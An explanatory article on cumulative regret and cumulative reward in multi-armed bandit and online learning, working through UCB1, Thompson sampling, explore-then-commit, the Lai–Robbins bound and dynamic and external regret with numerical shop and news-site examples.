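# Cumulative regret and cumulative reward as measures of success for online learning systems, and their limits

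## What do cumulative reward and cumulative regret measure?

An online learning system chooses actions, observes the results and updates its choices while it is in use. Such systems select the advertisements on a web page, set the price of a product or pick the route of a data packet through a network. Some of a system's choices will turn out badly while it learns, so a measure of its success has to include the results of those choices. Cumulative reward is the total reward the system earned over a period of use. Cumulative regret is the total that a benchmark, usually the single best action, would have earned over that period, minus what the system earned. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, describes regret as a common performance measure in online learning and notes that it compares the system with the best rule in a restricted set rather than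 with perfect choices.

### The bandit problem

Suppose an online shop has several versions of a message inviting visitors to buy, and must decide which one to show each visitor without knowing which sells best. The traditional method is an A/B test, which shows each version to a fixed group of visitors and compares the sales afterwards. Alternatively, a program can move visitors towards the better version as the sales come in. *Bandit Algorithms*, by Lattimore and Szepesvári, introduces this approach with a similar example, a "buy it now" button placed at the top or the bottom of a page.

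The simplest model of this situation is the multi-armed bandit, named after the "one-armed bandit", old slang for a slot machine. The model has K arms (the messages) and a horizon of T rounds (one per visitor). In each round the system chooses one arm and receives a reward, for instance 1 if the visitor buys and 0 otherwise. Each arm has a fixed reward distribution that the system does not know, and each reward is drawn from the chosen arm's distribution, independently of past rounds. The system sees only that reward, so it never learns what the same visitor would have done on seeing another message. A policy is a rule that picks the next arm based on past choices and rewards.

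In each round, the shop therefore has to choose between exploiting and exploring. It exploits by showing the message with the best sales so far, and explores by showing another message, whose sales may be lower only because of bad luck.

A bandit problem assumes that today's choice has no effect on tomorrow's visitors, which is often false. For example, a customer who receives a reminder every day may stop reading them. A Markov decision process (MDP) covers such cases by adding a state, such as the number of reminders the customer has had this week. Each action yields a reward and also changes the state in which the system acts next, so a good policy has to account for later rewards as well as the immediate one. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) explains that the state has to summarise everything in the history that matters for what follows,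 and treats the bandit as a special case of an MDP.

### Defining regret

The cumulative reward, S, is the sum of the T rewards in one run. S is random, because the same policy facing the same arms can collect a different total in another run. Comparing policies therefore requires a way to rank distributions of totals. The usual convention is to rank them by their mean, E[S], although Lattimore and Szepesvári point out that a cautious user may prefer a lower mean with less chance of a very poor total.

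Let μᵢ be the mean reward of arm i and μ⋆ the largest of these means. The cumulative regret is then

R = T μ⋆ − E[S].

Cumulative regret is never negative, and it is zero only if the system chooses a best arm in every round. For any particular bandit, always playing the best arm gives zero regret, but that policy is no help to someone who does not know which arm is best. A shop that always shows message A has zero regret if A is the best message and a large regret if it is not. Designers therefore aim for a policy with low regret on every bandit that the system might plausibly face.

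A different way of writing regret shows where it comes from. Call the difference Δᵢ = μ⋆ − μᵢ the gap of arm i, and let Nᵢ be its pull count, the number of rounds in which the system chose it. The system chooses exactly one arm per round, so the pull counts add up to T, and the benchmark's total T μ⋆ equals the sum over arms of μ⋆ E[Nᵢ]. Each time the system chooses arm i, the reward has mean μᵢ whatever happened before, so E[S] equals the sum over arms of μᵢ E[Nᵢ]. Subtracting the second sum from the first gives

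R = Σᵢ Δᵢ E[Nᵢ].

Expected regret is thus the sum, over arms, of the gap times the expected pull count. The best arm contributes nothing, since its gap is zero. A message with a gap of 0.3 adds as much regret in 1,000 showings as a message with a gap of 0.1 adds in 3,000, so to keep regret low, a system must drop the worst arms soonest. The formula needs the expectation of Nᵢ even when the policy is deterministic, because the policy's choices depend on random earlier rewards.

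The idea of regret has two origins. Lattimore and Szepesvári credit it to Herbert Robbins's 1952 paper, which restated the bandit problem two decades after William Thompson had raised it in connection with medical trials. They do not find the decomposition there, but it does appear in Lai and Robbins's 1985 paper. *Evaluating AI Investment Strategies* (Aldridge, 2026) instead traces regret as a performance criterion to James Hannan's 1957 work on repeated games. Hannan's player had much more information than a bandit system. As *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) recounts, the player knew the payoffs of the game and saw every move the opponent made. Later authors removed both advantages, which led to a bandit problem where an adversary sets the rewards instead of a fixed distribution.

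### A worked example, and three kinds of regret

Take a shop with two messages and 10,000 visitors. The stronger message sells to 60 per cent of those who see it and the weaker one to 50 per cent. The system shows the weaker message to 3,000 visitors and the stronger one to the other 7,000. Its expected reward is

7,000 × 0.6 + 3,000 × 0.5 = 5,700 sales.

Showing the stronger message to everyone would bring in 6,000 sales on average, so the regret is 300. The decomposition gives the same figure more directly, by multiplying the gap of 0.1 by the 3,000 showings of the weaker message.

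The shop will probably not make exactly 5,700 sales. A reward that equals 1 with probability p, and otherwise 0, has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.24 for the stronger message and 0.25 for the weaker. The variance of total sales is therefore 7,000 × 0.24 + 3,000 × 0.25 = 2,430, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 49. If the shop repeated the exercise many times with the same allocation of messages, about two thirds of the repetitions would produce between 5,650 and 5,750 sales.

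This is why there is more than one kind of regret. Realised regret is T μ⋆ minus the total reward earned in one run. In the shop it is 250 after a lucky run with 5,750 sales and 350 after an unlucky one with 5,650, although the system made equally good choices in both. Pseudo-regret replaces each reward with the mean of the arm that produced it, so it equals the sum of gap times pull count in that run, which is 300 in both cases. Expected regret is the average of the pseudo-regret over all possible runs. The two can differ because the pull counts also vary between runs. A system that shows the weaker message to 1,000 visitors in half of its runs and to 5,000 in the other half has a pseudo-regret of 100 or 500 in any one run and an expected regret of 300.

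Lattimore and Szepesvári consider pseudo-regret arguably the better measure of a policy's skill, because it leaves out the noise in the rewards. For example, a system that showed the stronger message to all 10,000 visitors would have zero pseudo-regret, but its realised regret would swing by about 49 sales either way and would be negative in roughly half of the runs. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, also prefer pseudo-regret, because a bound on it that holds with high probability captures the risk of exploring without the variance of the rewards obscuring it.

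The literature does not use these terms consistently. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi use "pseudo-regret" for the average called expected regret here. They reserve "expected regret" for a comparison with the arm that did best in hindsight, on the rewards that actually occurred. The hindsight version is larger. Suppose a shop has two messages, and half of visitors buy whichever one they see. Neither choice is a mistake, so R is zero. But over 10,000 visitors, the total sales each message would have produced have a standard deviation of 50, and the higher of the two totals averages about 5,028 if the draws are independent. Any policy averages 5,000 sales, so its hindsight regret is about 28 on average. With a hundred times as many visitors, that regret would be ten times as large, because chance fluctuations grow with the square root of the number of visitors.

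For this reason, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi work with pseudo-regret, R. In general, no bound on hindsight regret can grow more slowly than √T, whereas good policies keep R to the order of log T. Wu and colleagues define regret in hindsight and state that it has the same mean as pseudo-regret, which is not quite right when chance can decide which arm has the highest total reward.

### One aim, two measures

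In a single fixed problem, maximising expected reward is the same as minimising expected regret. The first term of R, T μ⋆, depends only on the arms and the horizon, so no policy can change it. Each extra sale a policy makes on average therefore lowers its regret by one, and the two measures rank all policies in the same order.

However, the two measures can differ when they are used to compare results across problems. Suppose that a second shop also has 10,000 visitors and its system also shows the weaker message 3,000 times, but its two messages sell to 30 and 20 per cent of visitors. It expects 2,700 sales, less than half of the first shop's 5,700, yet its regret is also 300. The rewards differ because the visitors and goods differ, while the regret is the same because the systems chose equally well. Regret is therefore more convenient for theory, because a single bound can cover a whole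 class of problems, whereas a statement about reward would have to include the best arm's expected reward for each one.

Subtracting the benchmark removes the general level of the rewards but not their scale. If every sale counted as ten pounds instead of one unit, the regret would be 3,000 even though nobody's behaviour had changed. Comparing two regret figures means little unless their units and horizons match.

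Cumulative reward is easier to measure in practice than cumulative regret. The shop can calculate its reward from its sales records. To calculate its regret, it would also need the mean of the best message, which is what it set out to learn, and its records don't show the sales that another message would have made. In simulations, researchers can calculate regret because they choose the means themselves. Lattimore and Szepesvári, for instance, ask readers to run a simple policy 1,000 times on arms with means of 0.5 and 0.6 and record the pseudo-regret of each run. Outside simulations, a regret figure has to be estimated or partly assumed.

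### Sublinear regret

The total regret of a system that keeps exploring rises for as long as the system is in use, so the usual test of learning is how fast the regret rises. Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than the horizon, T, so that the average regret per round, R/T, tends to zero as T grows. This property is also called "no-regret", which is misleading because the total may grow without limit. Wu and colleagues treat sublinear regret as the minimum requirement and consider a system that doesn't meet it to be failing to learn.

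Follow-the-leader is a simple policy that fails the test. It tries each arm once, then always plays the arm with the highest average so far. Suppose two arms have means of 0.6 and 0.5. The first trial of the better arm yields 0 with probability 0.4, and the first trial of the worse arm yields 1 with probability 0.5, so both happen in 20 per cent of runs. In those runs, the better arm's average stays at 0 and the worse arm's average stays above 0, so the system plays the worse arm for ever. These runs alone add about 0.2 × 0.1 × T to the expected regret over T rounds, or 0.02 per round, however long the system runs.

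By contrast, suppose a policy plays the worse arm about 30√T times in T rounds. In 10,000 rounds it plays that arm 3,000 times, for a regret of 300, or 0.03 per round, as in the worked example. In a million rounds it plays that arm 30,000 times and its regret grows to 3,000, but its average regret falls to 0.003 per round. This policy meets the standard and follow-the-leader does not, even though the policy's average regret at 10,000 rounds is higher than the 0.02 that those stuck runs contribute.

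With a finite number of arms, the decomposition limits how often the system can play inferior arms. If the smallest gap above zero is Δ, the expected share of rounds spent on them is at most R/(TΔ), which tends to zero whenever R/T does. A system with sublinear regret therefore plays a best arm almost all of the time in the long run, but it can still be certain to choose an inferior arm in a particular late round. For example, a system that showed the weaker message only to visitors number 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on would do so 14 times in 10,000 rounds, the last time to visitor 8,192, for a regret of 1.4. Low average regret also does not imply high rewards. If the best message sells to 2 per cent of visitors, an average regret near zero means sales to about 2 per cent of visitors.

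Lattimore and Szepesvári call sublinear regret on every bandit in the class a relatively weak objective. For example, regret proportional to T/log T is sublinear, but at that rate, lengthening the horizon from a thousand rounds to a billion would only cut the average regret per round to a third of its earlier value.

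## How does regret weigh exploration against exploitation, and how low can it go?

Whenever a system chooses an inferior arm, regret grows by the gap between that arm and the best one, whether the system chose it to learn about it or because chance had made it look best. Too much exploration adds regret through unnecessary trials, and too little adds regret through mistakes that more trials would have prevented. The amount of exploration that minimizes regret depends on the gaps, the noise in the rewards and the horizon.

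### Explore-then-commit

The explore-then-commit policy is simple enough that we can calculate exactly how much regret comes from exploration and how much from exploitation. The system tries each arm m times, then plays the arm with the higher average reward in every remaining round. *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies* (Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore, 2016) gives the example of a company that runs an A/B test on two website layouts and displays the winner for the rest of the month.

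Suppose that two arms have normally distributed rewards with standard deviation 1, that the gap Δ is 0.1 and that the horizon T is 100,000. The trials include m plays of the inferior arm, at a cost of mΔ. Afterwards T − 2m rounds remain, and each of them costs Δ if the system has committed to the wrong arm. If p is the probability of that mistake, the expected regret is

R = mΔ + (T − 2m)Δp.

The difference between the two averages has mean Δ and standard deviation √(2/m). The system commits to the wrong arm when chance pushes this difference below zero, so p = Φ(−Δ√(m/2)), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Three values of m give very different results:

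| Trials per arm (m) | Chance of committing to the wrong arm | Cost of the trials | Expected cost of a wrong commitment | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24% | 10 | 2,393 | 2,403 |
| 1,400 | 0.4% | 140 | 40 | 180 |
| 20,000 | practically zero | 2,000 | practically zero | 2,000 |

With 100 trials per arm, the noise in the comparison (a standard deviation of 0.14) is larger than the gap, and the system picks the wrong arm in almost a quarter of runs. With 20,000 trials per arm, it almost never picks the wrong arm, but it uses the worse arm for a fifth of the horizon, when it could have dropped it much earlier. The best number of trials per arm, m, is about 1,450, where one more trial of each arm adds as much expected regret as it removes. The regret of 180 is an average over runs. With m = 1,400, the pseudo-regret of a single run is either 140 or 9,860.

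Finding the best m requires knowing the gap. If the gap were 1 instead of 0.1, 32 trials per arm would be enough, and the regret would be about 35. Using 1,400 trials per arm would raise the regret to 1,400. If the gap were 0.01, the best m would be about 14,000. Garivier and colleagues conclude that no fixed number of trials is a reasonable choice when the gap is unknown.

A designer can still choose m to guard against the worst gap. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) does this for two arms with rewards between 0 and 1. The trials add at most m to regret. With high probability, the averages are accurate enough that committing to the wrong arm adds at most a constant times √(log T / m) in each later round. Balancing m against T√(log T / m) gives an m of order T^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor, and regret of the same order. For 100,000 rounds, T^(2/3) is about 2,150.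 Policies that adjust their exploration based on observed rewards can achieve much lower regret.

### Why a greedy policy gets stuck

A greedy policy, such as follow-the-leader, always plays the arm that currently looks best. Its regret can grow in proportion to T because, if it underrates the best arm, it stops playing that arm and receives no further evidence about it. Overrating an inferior arm is less harmful because the policy keeps playing that arm and corrects the estimate as it collects more rewards.

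Prior knowledge about the arms can prevent this. Suppose a shop's weaker message sells to 50 per cent of visitors and its stronger one to 60 per cent, but an unlucky start has made the stronger one look worse. By showing the weaker message, the shop will confirm that it sells to 50 per cent, but could still believe that the other sells to 40 per cent. If the shop knew that the two rates add up to 110 per cent, it could work out from the same sales that the other message sells to 60 per cent.

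Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, turn this idea into a general test. They define a decoy as an alternative set of mean rewards, consistent with what the system knows in advance, in which an inferior arm keeps its true mean but becomes the best arm. For problems with finitely many possible sets of means, they prove that greedy has sublinear regret from any starting data if and only if no decoy exists. If a decoy exists, a greedy system that starts with one sample per arm has a positive probability of playing the decoy's arm forever. That probability may be very small, so the system can perform well for a long time even though its regret is linear in theory.

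Greedy also does better when there are many good arms. When one arm disappoints, the system switches to another, so it explores as a side effect, and the good arms are unlikely to all disappoint. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (2020) shows that regret in this setting is sublinear, though not optimal. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) reports experiments with many arms in which greedy beat the leading alternatives. It also gives a simple case where greedy misses the best arm with probability at least 0.01.

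Exploring at random in a fixed share of rounds prevents the system from getting stuck, but regret still grows linearly. If the shop picks a message at random for 5 per cent of its visitors, it shows the weaker one to at least 2.5 per cent of them for ever, and loses at least 0.0025 sales per visitor. To avoid this, the share of random choices has to shrink over time. Slivkins shows that a share of order t^(−1/3) in round t, ignoring logarithmic factors, gives regret of order T^(2/3). This is no better than explore-then-commit, because the system still tries an obviously bad arm at random as often as one that is nearly the best.

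### UCB1: acting on an optimistic estimate

UCB1 (from "upper confidence bound") directs its exploration at arms that might still turn out to be the best. It is designed for rewards between 0 and 1 and begins by playing each arm once. In each later round t, it calculates an index for every arm i,

index = (average reward of arm i) + √(2 ln t / nᵢ),

where nᵢ is the arm's pull count so far. It plays the arm with the highest index, observes the reward and updates that arm's average and pull count. According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), indices of this kind originate with Lai and Robbins, and Auer and colleagues introduced the finite-time version with its analysis.

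The second term measures how far the arm's true mean could plausibly lie above its average. Suppose the shop has shown message A to 900 visitors and sold to 60 per cent of them, and message B to 100 visitors and sold to 50 per cent. At t = 1,000, A's index is 0.60 + 0.12 = 0.72 and B's is 0.50 + 0.37 = 0.87. UCB1 therefore shows B next, although A has the higher average. If half of the visitors who see B keep buying, B's index falls as it is shown more often, and UCB1 returns to A once it has shown B about 280 times in all.

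Optimism leads the system to explore, since an arm can have a high index either because its rewards have been good or because the system has tried it too rarely to rule it out. Playing the first kind of arm is likely to earn a high reward, and playing the second kind shrinks the uncertainty, so the system cannot remain wrongly optimistic for long. An arm that the system ignores keeps the same pull count while ln t grows, so its index slowly rises until the system tries it again. The best arm can therefore recover from an unlucky start, whereas a greedy policy might never try it again.

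A short argument in Slivkins's textbook shows how this limits regret. It uses ln T in place of ln t, and assumes that every arm's average stays within √(2 ln T / nᵢ) of its true mean, which fails with probability at most 2/T². The best arm's index is then at least μ⋆, its true mean. If the system plays inferior arm i, that arm's index must be at least as high. But its index is at most its own mean plus 2√(2 ln T / nᵢ). Its gap Δᵢ is therefore no larger than 2√(2 ln T / nᵢ), and rearranging gives

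nᵢ ≤ 8 ln T / Δᵢ².

Multiplying by the gap shows that arm i contributes at most about 8 ln T / Δᵢ to the regret. The bound grows with the logarithm of T, far more slowly than T^(2/3). For two messages with a gap of 0.1 and 100,000 visitors, the weaker message is shown at most about 9,200 times, and the regret is at most about 920.

### Thompson sampling: acting on a random draw

Thompson sampling explores by chance, in proportion to its uncertainty. The system starts with a prior, a probability distribution describing what each arm's mean might be. After each reward it uses Bayes' rule to update this distribution, and the result is called the posterior. Each round then has three steps:

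1. Draw one possible mean for each arm from that arm's posterior.
2. Play the arm with the highest draw.
3. Update the posterior of that arm with the reward.

If each purchase counts as 1 and the prior treats all sales rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the posterior after s sales and f failures is a beta distribution with parameters s + 1 and f + 1. In the shop above, the posterior for A centres on 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.016, and the posterior for B on 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.049. B's draw is higher than A's in about 3 per cent of cases, so the system shows B to about 3 per cent of its next visitors. With the same data, UCB1 would show B to all of the next 180 or so visitors.

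Thompson sampling selects each arm with probability equal to the posterior probability that it is the best. An arm with few trials has a wide posterior, so a value drawn from it is sometimes very high. As evidence against the arm builds up, high draws become rarer, but their probability never reaches zero.

Thompson sampling dates from 1933, but finite-time guarantees came much later. *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (2011) proves that for two arms with gap Δ, expected regret is at most of order ln T / Δ + 1/Δ³. The first term has the same form as UCB1's bound. The second does not grow with T, but it can be large. For a gap of 0.1, ignoring constants, it is 1,000, while the first is about 115 at 100,000 rounds. An upper bound may lie far above a method's typical regret, so these figures do not show that Thompson sampling is worse than UCB1.

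### The Lai–Robbins lower bound

Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that logarithmic growth is the best any broadly reliable policy can achieve. Ganesaraman and Kulkarni (2026), in *Data Driven Block Replacement Scheduling*, write the result for a system that learns how often to replace a group of machines. In the notation used here, it is

lim inf R / ln T ≥ Σ Δᵢ / KL(Pᵢ, P⋆) as T → ∞.

The sum runs over the inferior arms, Pᵢ is the reward distribution of arm i and P⋆ is that of the best arm. This form holds when all arms belong to one family of distributions described by a single number, such as sale-or-no-sale rewards with different sales rates. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence one reward from arm i provides, on average, that it did not come from the best arm. For sales rates q (arm i) and r (the best arm), it equals

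KL = q ln(q/r) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − r)).

The bound applies only to consistent policies. A policy is consistent if, on every bandit in the class, its regret grows more slowly than T^a for every a > 0. Without this condition the bound would be false, since a policy that always plays arm 1 has zero regret whenever arm 1 is best.

The bound holds because a consistent policy must also perform well in situations it has not yet ruled out. Suppose a second bandit is identical to the first except that an inferior arm i is now slightly better than all the others. The two bandits differ only in the rewards from arm i. After n plays of that arm, the chance that the second bandit would produce rewards typical of the first is roughly e^(−n·KL). If it did, the system would neglect arm i, and its regret would be proportional to T. To keep regret on the second bandit low, that chance must be about 1/T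 or less, so n must be at least about ln T / KL. The system has to make these plays on the first bandit too, because it can't reliably distinguish the two without them.

For messages with sales rates of 50 and 60 per cent, KL is 0.0204, so the bound implies about 560 showings of the weaker message among 100,000 visitors, and a regret of about 56 lost sales. Each tenfold increase in visitors adds about 113 showings and 11 lost sales. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* notes that KL-UCB, a refinement of UCB1 that builds its index from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, attains the constant in the lower bound.

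For normal rewards with standard deviation 1, KL equals Δ²/2 and the bound becomes 2 ln T / Δ. With a gap of 0.1 and 100,000 rounds, this is 230, more than the regret of 180 that explore-then-commit achieved in the table. This does not contradict the bound, because m = 1,400 was chosen with knowledge of the gap, and Garivier and colleagues show that this knowledge lowers the limit to ln T / (2Δ), or 58. The bound also describes growth as T tends to infinity, and smaller terms can still matter at 100,000 rounds.

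An experiment with real ratings shows how large those smaller terms can be. Balsubramani (2026), in *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger*, ran several policies on the ten most-rated films in the MovieLens ratings dataset, with a reward of 1 for a rating of at least four stars. After 20,000 rounds, three policies that match the Lai–Robbins constant in the long run (KL-UCB, Thompson sampling and IMED) had regret between 53 and 81 per cent of the value given by the Lai–Robbins formula. UCB1's regret was 643, about four times that value. The formula is therefore a guide to how regret grows in the long run, but a poor lower bound on regret at a particular horizon.

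Comparison with the bound also shows how much regret a system adds by separating exploration from exploitation. Garivier and colleagues studied versions of explore-then-commit that decide from the data when to stop exploring. When the gap is unknown, the best of these has regret of about 4 ln T / Δ in the long run, twice that of the best policy that never commits. Knowing the gap lowers both figures, but the first is still twice the second. A system that has committed cannot switch if later rewards are poor, so it has to collect more evidence before committing. *Double Explore-then-Commit* (2020) points out that existing methods that update in batches have the same weakness because they are based on the two-stage design.

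However, a system's regret can fall below the standard bound if it learns about one arm while playing another. In Ganesaraman and Kulkarni's problem, each arm is an interval between scheduled replacements. Running the machines for a long interval reveals what every shorter interval would have cost, so the system hardly needs to try intervals shorter than the best one. In their analysis, only intervals longer than the best one contribute to the logarithmic growth of regret.

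### The worst case

The Lai–Robbins bound applies to one fixed bandit as the horizon grows. Someone who must choose a policy without knowing the gaps may prefer a guarantee that holds for every bandit at a given horizon. The best possible such guarantee is regret of order √(KT) for K arms and T rounds, if the rewards have a limited range or noise level.

Suppose a system has K arms and T rounds, the noise has standard deviation 1, and one arm is better than the rest by Δ. Detecting the difference takes about 1/Δ² plays per arm, or K/Δ² in all. If Δ is about √(K/T), this takes all T rounds. The system therefore cannot reliably find the best arm in time and loses about √(K/T) in a large share of the rounds, so its regret is of order √(KT). A larger gap would be easier to detect, while a smaller one would reduce the loss per round.

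Explore-then-commit shows the same pattern. With two arms, 100,000 rounds and the best m for each gap, its expected regret is about 35 for a gap of 1, 180 for a gap of 0.1 and 325 for a gap of 0.02. For a gap of 0.001 it is below 50, because choosing an arm at random would give an expected regret of only 50. The peak regret is close to √T, which is 316.

The logarithmic and square-root rates are compatible because they treat the gaps differently. The logarithmic rate holds the gaps fixed as T grows, so the system eventually has plenty of time to detect them. The square-root rate uses the hardest gaps for each T, and these shrink as T grows. A bound such as 8 ln T / Δ grows without limit as Δ approaches zero, but actual regret can never exceed TΔ.

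Slivkins uses this fact to derive the worst-case rate from the logarithmic one. Arms with gaps below some threshold ε add at most εT to the regret in total. Each of the other arms adds at most a constant times ln T / ε, so together they add at most a constant times K ln T / ε. Choosing ε to make the two amounts equal gives a regret bound of order √(KT ln T), which holds for every bandit. UCB1 satisfies both this bound and the logarithmic one. A later variant, MOSS, removes the logarithmic factor from the worst-case rate. For two arms with normal rewards, Garivier and colleagues present a policy whose regret has the best possible constant in the long run and the best possible order in the worst case.

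### What sets the exchange rate

Regret treats a unit of reward lost now as equal to a unit gained later, as long as both fall within the horizon. The value of a trial therefore depends on how many rounds are left to use the information from it. With a gap of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, explore-then-commit should try each arm about 140 times if it has 1,000 rounds, and about 2,280 times if it has a million. Exploration takes up about 28 per cent of the shorter run and about 0.5 per cent of the longer one.

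Choosing m for the wrong horizon can greatly increase regret. A system that tried each arm only 140 times at the start of a million rounds would commit to the wrong arm in a fifth of runs, and its expected regret would be about 20,000, against 265 for the best m. UCB1 doesn't need T in advance because its index uses ln t. Other policies can restart in phases of 2, 4, 8, 16 rounds and so on, treating each phase as a new problem with a known horizon. Slivkins notes that this "doubling trick" keeps the theoretical guarantees but is not very practical, since the system discards everything it has learned at each restart.

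Regret excludes the value of anything the system learns for use after the horizon. Suppose a company tests two layouts on 1,000 visitors and then shows the winner to the next million, with the same gap and noise as before. Regret over the test is lowest, at about 28.5, when the system tries each layout roughly 140 times and then shows the better performer to the remaining test visitors. Splitting the whole test equally would raise regret to 50 but reduce the chance of choosing the wrong layout from 20 per cent to 6. This would add more than 14,000 units of reward on average over the next million visitors, but the test's regret would not include that gain. The company should either extend the horizon to include those later visitors or use a measure such as simple regret, which measures only the quality of the final choice.

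Multiplying every reward by ten, noise included, does not change the best m for explore-then-commit, because the regret from exploring and the regret from committing to the wrong option both grow tenfold. It does change how UCB1 behaves, because UCB1's formula assumes rewards between 0 and 1. If the shop counted each sale as ten pounds without adjusting the formula, the averages in the earlier example would be 6 and 5, but B's exploration bonus would still be 0.37. UCB1 would then behave like a greedy policy and, unless A's average fell, would not return to B for more than 10²¹ visitors.

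Changing the value of one outcome relative to another can change which arm is best. If a shop subtracts five units for every returned purchase, its best-selling message may no longer be the best arm. The designer makes these judgements when defining the reward, and regret then adds up the results regardless of who bears them. Slivkins and colleagues observe that the current user bears the burden of exploration, while later users get most of the benefit.

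## Regret compared with what?

The regret bounds above assume that each arm's mean reward never changes, so the best arm is the same in every round. In practice, mean rewards often change over time, and the system's own choices can change them. Several benchmarks are then reasonable, and the same behaviour can have regret that is zero, negative or proportional to the horizon, depending on which benchmark the designer picks.

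### A world that changes

Suppose arm A pays 1 in each of the first 500 rounds and 0 in each of the next 500, while arm B does the reverse. Let rₜ(a) be the reward that arm a offers in round t, and aₜ the arm that the system plays. External regret, also called static regret, is the hindsight regret described earlier, with the best single arm as the benchmark:

external regret = maxₐ Σₜ rₜ(a) − Σₜ rₜ(aₜ).

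Dynamic regret compares the system with the best arm in every round:

dynamic regret = Σₜ maxₐ rₜ(a) − Σₜ rₜ(aₜ).

If the rewards are random, their means can replace rₜ. In the example, either arm alone earns 500 over the 1,000 rounds, and the best sequence (A, then B) earns 1,000.

| Behaviour | Total reward | External regret | Dynamic regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play A | 500 | 0 | 500 |
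| Play A, then move to B after ten zeros in a row | 990 | −490 | 10 |
| Pick an arm at random in every round (average) | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Play B for 500 rounds, then A | 0 | 500 | 1,000 |

A system that always plays A has zero external regret, because always playing B would have earned no more. The system that moves to B in round 511 has negative external regret, because it earns 490 more than always playing any one arm would. Picking at random also gives zero external regret on average, so a score of zero isn't evidence that a system has learned anything.

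Dynamic regret exceeds external regret by 500 in every row, because the system's actions don't affect either benchmark. The two measures therefore rank these four behaviours in the same order, but a bound on dynamic regret is much stronger than the same bound on external regret. An external regret of at most 50 guarantees a reward of at least 450, while a dynamic regret of at most 50 guarantees at least 950. If the horizon T grows and the change still comes halfway, always playing A still has zero external regret, but its dynamic regret grows as T/2.

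Some benchmarks lie between these two. Switching regret compares the system with the best sequence that changes arms at most a given number of times. *Non-stationary Bandit Convex Optimization* (2025) also defines adaptive regret, the largest external regret over any stretch of rounds up to a chosen length. If that length is 500, always playing A has an adaptive regret of 500, because B earns 500 more than A in the second half. The system that moves to B after ten zeros has an adaptive regret of 10.

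### How much change can a system keep up with?

No system can guarantee low dynamic regret when rewards can change without limit. Suppose that before each round a fair coin decides which of two arms gives a reward of 1 and which gives 0. Over 10,000 rounds, the dynamic benchmark earns 10,000 and every system earns 5,000 on average, so every system has an average dynamic regret of 5,000.

Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, therefore put a limit on the amount of change. Between each round and the next, they take the largest change in any arm's mean, and they require these changes to add up to no more than a variation budget, V. The example with arms A and B uses a budget of 1, all of it between rounds 500 and 501. A slow drift could use the same budget over the whole horizon. They prove that the lowest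 dynamic regret a system can guarantee is of order

(KV)^(1/3) T^(2/3),

up to a factor that depends on the logarithm of K. For a million rounds and a budget of 1, T^(2/3) is 10,000, ten times the √T that is possible when the means are fixed. If V grows in proportion to T, dynamic regret does too.

The lower bound comes from dividing the horizon into batches of D rounds. In each batch, one randomly chosen arm is better than the others by about 1/√D, the hardest gap for a horizon of that length. Nothing the system learns in one batch helps in the next, so it loses about √D in each of the T/D batches, or T/√D in total. Shorter batches mean more regret but also use more of the budget V, since the means change by about 1/√D at each batch boundary. The budget therefore requires D to be at least about (T/V)^(2/3), and substituting this minimum into T/√D gives V^(1/3) T^(2/3).

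To reach this rate, a system has to forget old rewards, which make its estimates less noisy but may be out of date. The policy Rexp3 does this by restarting another policy, Exp3, at fixed intervals. Exp3 gives each arm a weight, picks arms at random with probabilities that depend mainly on the weights, and raises an arm's weight when that arm yields a reward. It divides each reward by the probability of having picked that arm, to correct for some arms being picked less often than others. For two arms, a million rounds and a budget of 1, Rexp3 would restart about every 11,000 rounds, each time discarding everything it had learned.

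Besbes and colleagues simulated Rexp3 on two arms whose means rose and fell in opposite directions. With a fixed budget of 3, regret grew roughly as T^0.70, close to the predicted T^0.67. When the budget grew as √T, regret grew as T^0.92, compared with a predicted T^0.83. When the budget grew almost in proportion to T, the exponent was about 1, so average regret per round hardly fell.

Forgetting makes a system perform worse if the world turns out to be stable. Qian and Wei (2026), in *Achieving Optimal Static and Dynamic Regret Simultaneously in Bandits with Deterministic Losses*, ask whether one system can have the best possible external and dynamic regret at once. Over T rounds, with a fixed number of arms and S − 1 changes, these are of order √T and √(ST). The first seems to require exploring in about 1/√T of the rounds, and the second in √(S/T) of them. With 10,000 rounds and 24 changes,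 those shares are 1 per cent and 5 per cent.

Negative external regret can resolve the conflict. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 0.5, while another usually gives 0 but sometimes gives 1 for a while. Each check on the second arm loses 0.5 during a bad period. During a good period, the system can stay with that arm and get 0.5 more per round than the best fixed arm, which offsets the losses from earlier checks. Qian and Wei use this to build an algorithm that achieves both rates, up to logarithmic factors, if the rewards have no noise, the number of changes is known and an adversary has set the whole sequence in advance. They also prove that no algorithm can do so if the adversary reacts to the system's choices, because the adversary can end each good period as soon as the system finds it.

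### A world that reacts

External regret has a deeper problem when the environment reacts to the learner's choices, even if the reactions are not hostile. Suppose a news site chooses between sensational and plain content in each of 1,000 rounds. Sensational content earns a reward of 0.6 and plain content 0.5, but showing sensational content lowers both rewards by 0.3 in the next round, perhaps because some readers feel misled and stay away.

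A site that always shows sensational content earns 0.6 in the first round and 0.3 in each later one, for a total of 300.3 over 1,000 rounds. External regret compares this total with what each kind of content would have earned in the same rounds, given what the site had already shown. Plain content would have earned 0.5 in the first round and 0.2 in each later one, for a total of 200.3. The site therefore has no external regret, even though it would have earned 500 if it had shown plain content from the start.

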